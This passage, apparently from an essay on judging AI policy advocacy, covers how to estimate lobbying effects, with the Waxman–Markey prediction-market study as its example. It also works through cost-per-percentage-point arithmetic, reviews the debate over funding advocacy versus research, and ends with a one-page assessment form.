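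A causal explanation with many links is less certain than it feels. If an investigator is 80% sure of each of five links, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only 33% sure of the whole chain. Candid accounts are also hard to get. Teles and Schmitt observe that advocates have every reason to exaggerate their own importance and admit their difficulties only to people they trust. An evaluator should therefore also interview the campaign's opponents and the staff of legislators who voted against its position.

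### Forecasts made before and after

A forecast gives a numerical estimate of what would have happened without the intervention, which is hard to get from any other method. The best example comes from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which failed in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. While Congress considered the bill, people could bet on its passage in a prediction market, whose price gave a running estimate of its chances.

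Meng and his colleague Ashwin Rode compared those prices with the stock market. If a company's shares rose when the bill became more likely to pass, investors expected the company to gain from it, and if they fell, to lose. Rode and Meng combined these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending in a model of competing lobbyists to estimate how the spending changed the bill's chances. The University of Chicago energy policy institute's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* puts the chance of passage at 55% without the lobbying and 42% with it. The companies that stood to gain spent more in total, but the other side's spending was more effective, so comparing budgets would have wrongly suggested that lobbying helped the bill.

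The 55% was estimated with a model, not observed directly, and a different model could give a different answer. The study covers only companies, so it can't show what environmental groups achieved. But it shows that lobbying can matter a great deal even when its effect isn't visible in any single vote.

Before a frontier AI campaign starts, independent forecasters could estimate the chance that Congress enacts a defined law by the end of 2028, with and without the campaign. The definition should exclude laws with no binding duties. Repeating the estimates every six months would show how the outlook had changed, but a rise from 5% to 8% in a year with a serious AI incident would be no evidence that the campaign worked, because the incident could explain the rise. No one can score both of the original estimates, because the campaign will either go ahead or not.

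Forecasts work better for smaller steps. Suppose a campaign plans to brief 20 named offices, and forecasters who know those offices expect three of them to cosponsor the bill without any briefing. If eight do, an investigator can trace those eight cases to find out whether the briefings made the difference. If only three do, the campaign probably achieved little, even if the meetings were friendly.

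### What a change in the odds costs

Once someone has a range for the effect, she can compare it with the cost. In an invented example, a bill has an 80% chance of being introduced, then a 40% chance of getting through committee, a 25% chance of passing both chambers and a 20% chance of being signed by the president. Each figure assumes the previous step succeeded, so multiplying them gives a 1.6% chance that the bill becomes law.

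Suppose a group spends $2 million on the committee stage, hoping to raise a bill's chance of passing committee from 40% to 50%. That would raise its chance of becoming law by 0.4 percentage points, to 2%, at a cost of $5 million per point. If the chance of passing committee rose only to 42%, as a pessimist might expect, the gain would be 0.08 points, at $25 million per point.

The campaign might also backfire. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it makes no difference in committee but turns the bill into a partisan cause, cutting the chance of passing both chambers from 25% to 15%. In that case, the chance of a law would fall by 0.64 percentage points, to 0.96%.

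| Assumption | Average change in the chance of a law | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped-for effect, no backfire | +0.40 points | $5 million |
| Hoped-for effect, 10% risk of backfire | +0.30 points | $6.8 million |
| Pessimistic effect, no backfire | +0.08 points | $25 million |
| Pessimistic effect, 10% risk of backfire | +0.008 points | $250 million |

A funder who thinks the law is worth $1 billion should pay up to $10 million to raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. She would approve the campaign if she believed either of the first two rows and refuse it if she believed either of the last two. With the pessimistic effect, a backfire risk above about one in nine would make the campaign harmful on average, even if it were free. She should therefore investigate how likely this bill is to become partisan and what the group would do about it.

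Two refinements usually raise the estimated cost. The first is to include the chance of enforcement in the chain, because a law that nobody enforces is worth less. The second is to account for the next million dollars generally buying less than the last. emLab, Meng's research group, reports diminishing returns to lobbying on Waxman–Markey for both winners and losers.

### What evaluators of AI policy groups have published

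Published assessments of AI policy groups tend to make recommendations without this kind of calculation. lgonza and a co-author call further funding for ControlAI "among the most cost-effective interventions", but their post gives no budget or estimate of how much ControlAI changed the chance of a law. Founders Pledge's assessment of the Horizon Institute is based on interviews and fellows' careers. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* is a guide to American nonprofits that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. When someone in the discussion under it asked which groups would make the best use of another dollar, a commenter with some knowledge of the field named the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project but gave no figures.

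This is understandable, because much of the work depends on private conversations, and a group that revealed which senator it had persuaded would lose her trust. CAIP's former staff member offers to put anyone considering a gift of $100,000 or more in touch with a private adviser. That may help large donors choose well, but smaller donors have to accept the result without seeing the evidence. A group could still publish its forecasts and costs without naming any office.

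### Whether to move money from research to advocacy

Without good measurements, people have long argued about where the money should go. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, estimated that three people research American AI governance for every one who advocates for it. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he argues that advocates should outnumber researchers. He says companies release models too early because they keep most of the profit and bear little of the harm. Researchers already understand that incentive, he says, and only political effort will change it. He thinks almost any rule that made developers get a second opinion from an insurer, auditor or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model would be better than none.

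His former colleague puts the ratio closer to five to one and says that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. The colleague suggests this is because the main funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and so fund the kind of work they know.

Funders who hesitate to support advocacy have two main worries. The first is that failed advocacy can make AI regulation partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research only wastes money. The second is that a weak group will use up the little time congressional staff have for AI. The former colleague doubts the second and mentions Senator Richard Blumenthal, who spoke at a CAIP event and has since attended others on AI safety. But Blumenthal was already interested, and a busy staffer may react differently after a poor briefing.

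One commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that advocates' efforts backfired when they took technical proposals to the Biden administration, because Republicans turned against the proposals once Biden had adopted them. Green-Lowe agreed that relying on an executive order had been careless and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. He also called bipartisan advocacy "harmless", which is too strong, because a bill with sponsors from both parties can still cancel state laws and put little in their place.

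CAIP's history doesn't settle the argument. Its former staff member concedes that it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and had no agreed direction, so funders may have been rejecting CAIP rather than advocacy in general. Both writers also had reason to blame the funders, because CAIP closed when it ran out of money.

The funding figures are also out of date. If election spending counts as advocacy, Public First Action's $80 million by September 2026 has greatly changed the balance between research and advocacy. A ratio of researchers to advocates also can't show what one more of either would achieve. Green-Lowe's series, outlined in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, includes a list of "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail or championed. Developing them takes someone who can turn a research paper into a bill and defend each clause to a committee's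 lawyers. Funders who sort applications into research and advocacy may have no obvious category for that person.

### An assessment form

A funder or campaign can put most of this on one page, using the form below. The campaign completes the first six lines before it spends anything, and somebody who works for neither the campaign nor its funder completes the rest. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a fuller framework for choosing projects, with nine conditions including effective champions and favourable timing.

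| Line | Write down | Don't accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | The measure, the public body and the deadline | "Government takes AI seriously" |
| 2. Person | Who must decide differently, and what would change her mind | "Policymakers" |
| 3. Starting position | What she has said or done so far, with dates | A guess made after the campaign |
| 4. Cost | All spending, including staff time and unpaid help | The cost of events alone |
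| 5. Forecast | An outsider's estimate with and without the campaign | The campaign's own estimate |
| 6. Stopping rule | The result, and the date, that would end the funding | "We will review progress" |
| 7. Outcome | The highest step on the ladder, with evidence | A count of meetings offered as influence |
| 8. Comparison | What happened to similar officials whom nobody approached | Supporters who had signed already |
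| 9. Rival explanation | The best other reason for the result, and the evidence against it | "The timing speaks for itself" |
| 10. Other groups | Who else worked on the decision, and what they claim | Full credit for everyone |
| 11. Harm | Sponsors lost, new opponents, powers given away | A blank |
| 12. Effect | Low, middle and high estimates of the change in the chance of a binding law | One number |
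| 13. Price | Cost per percentage point for each estimate on line 12 | "Highly cost-effective" |
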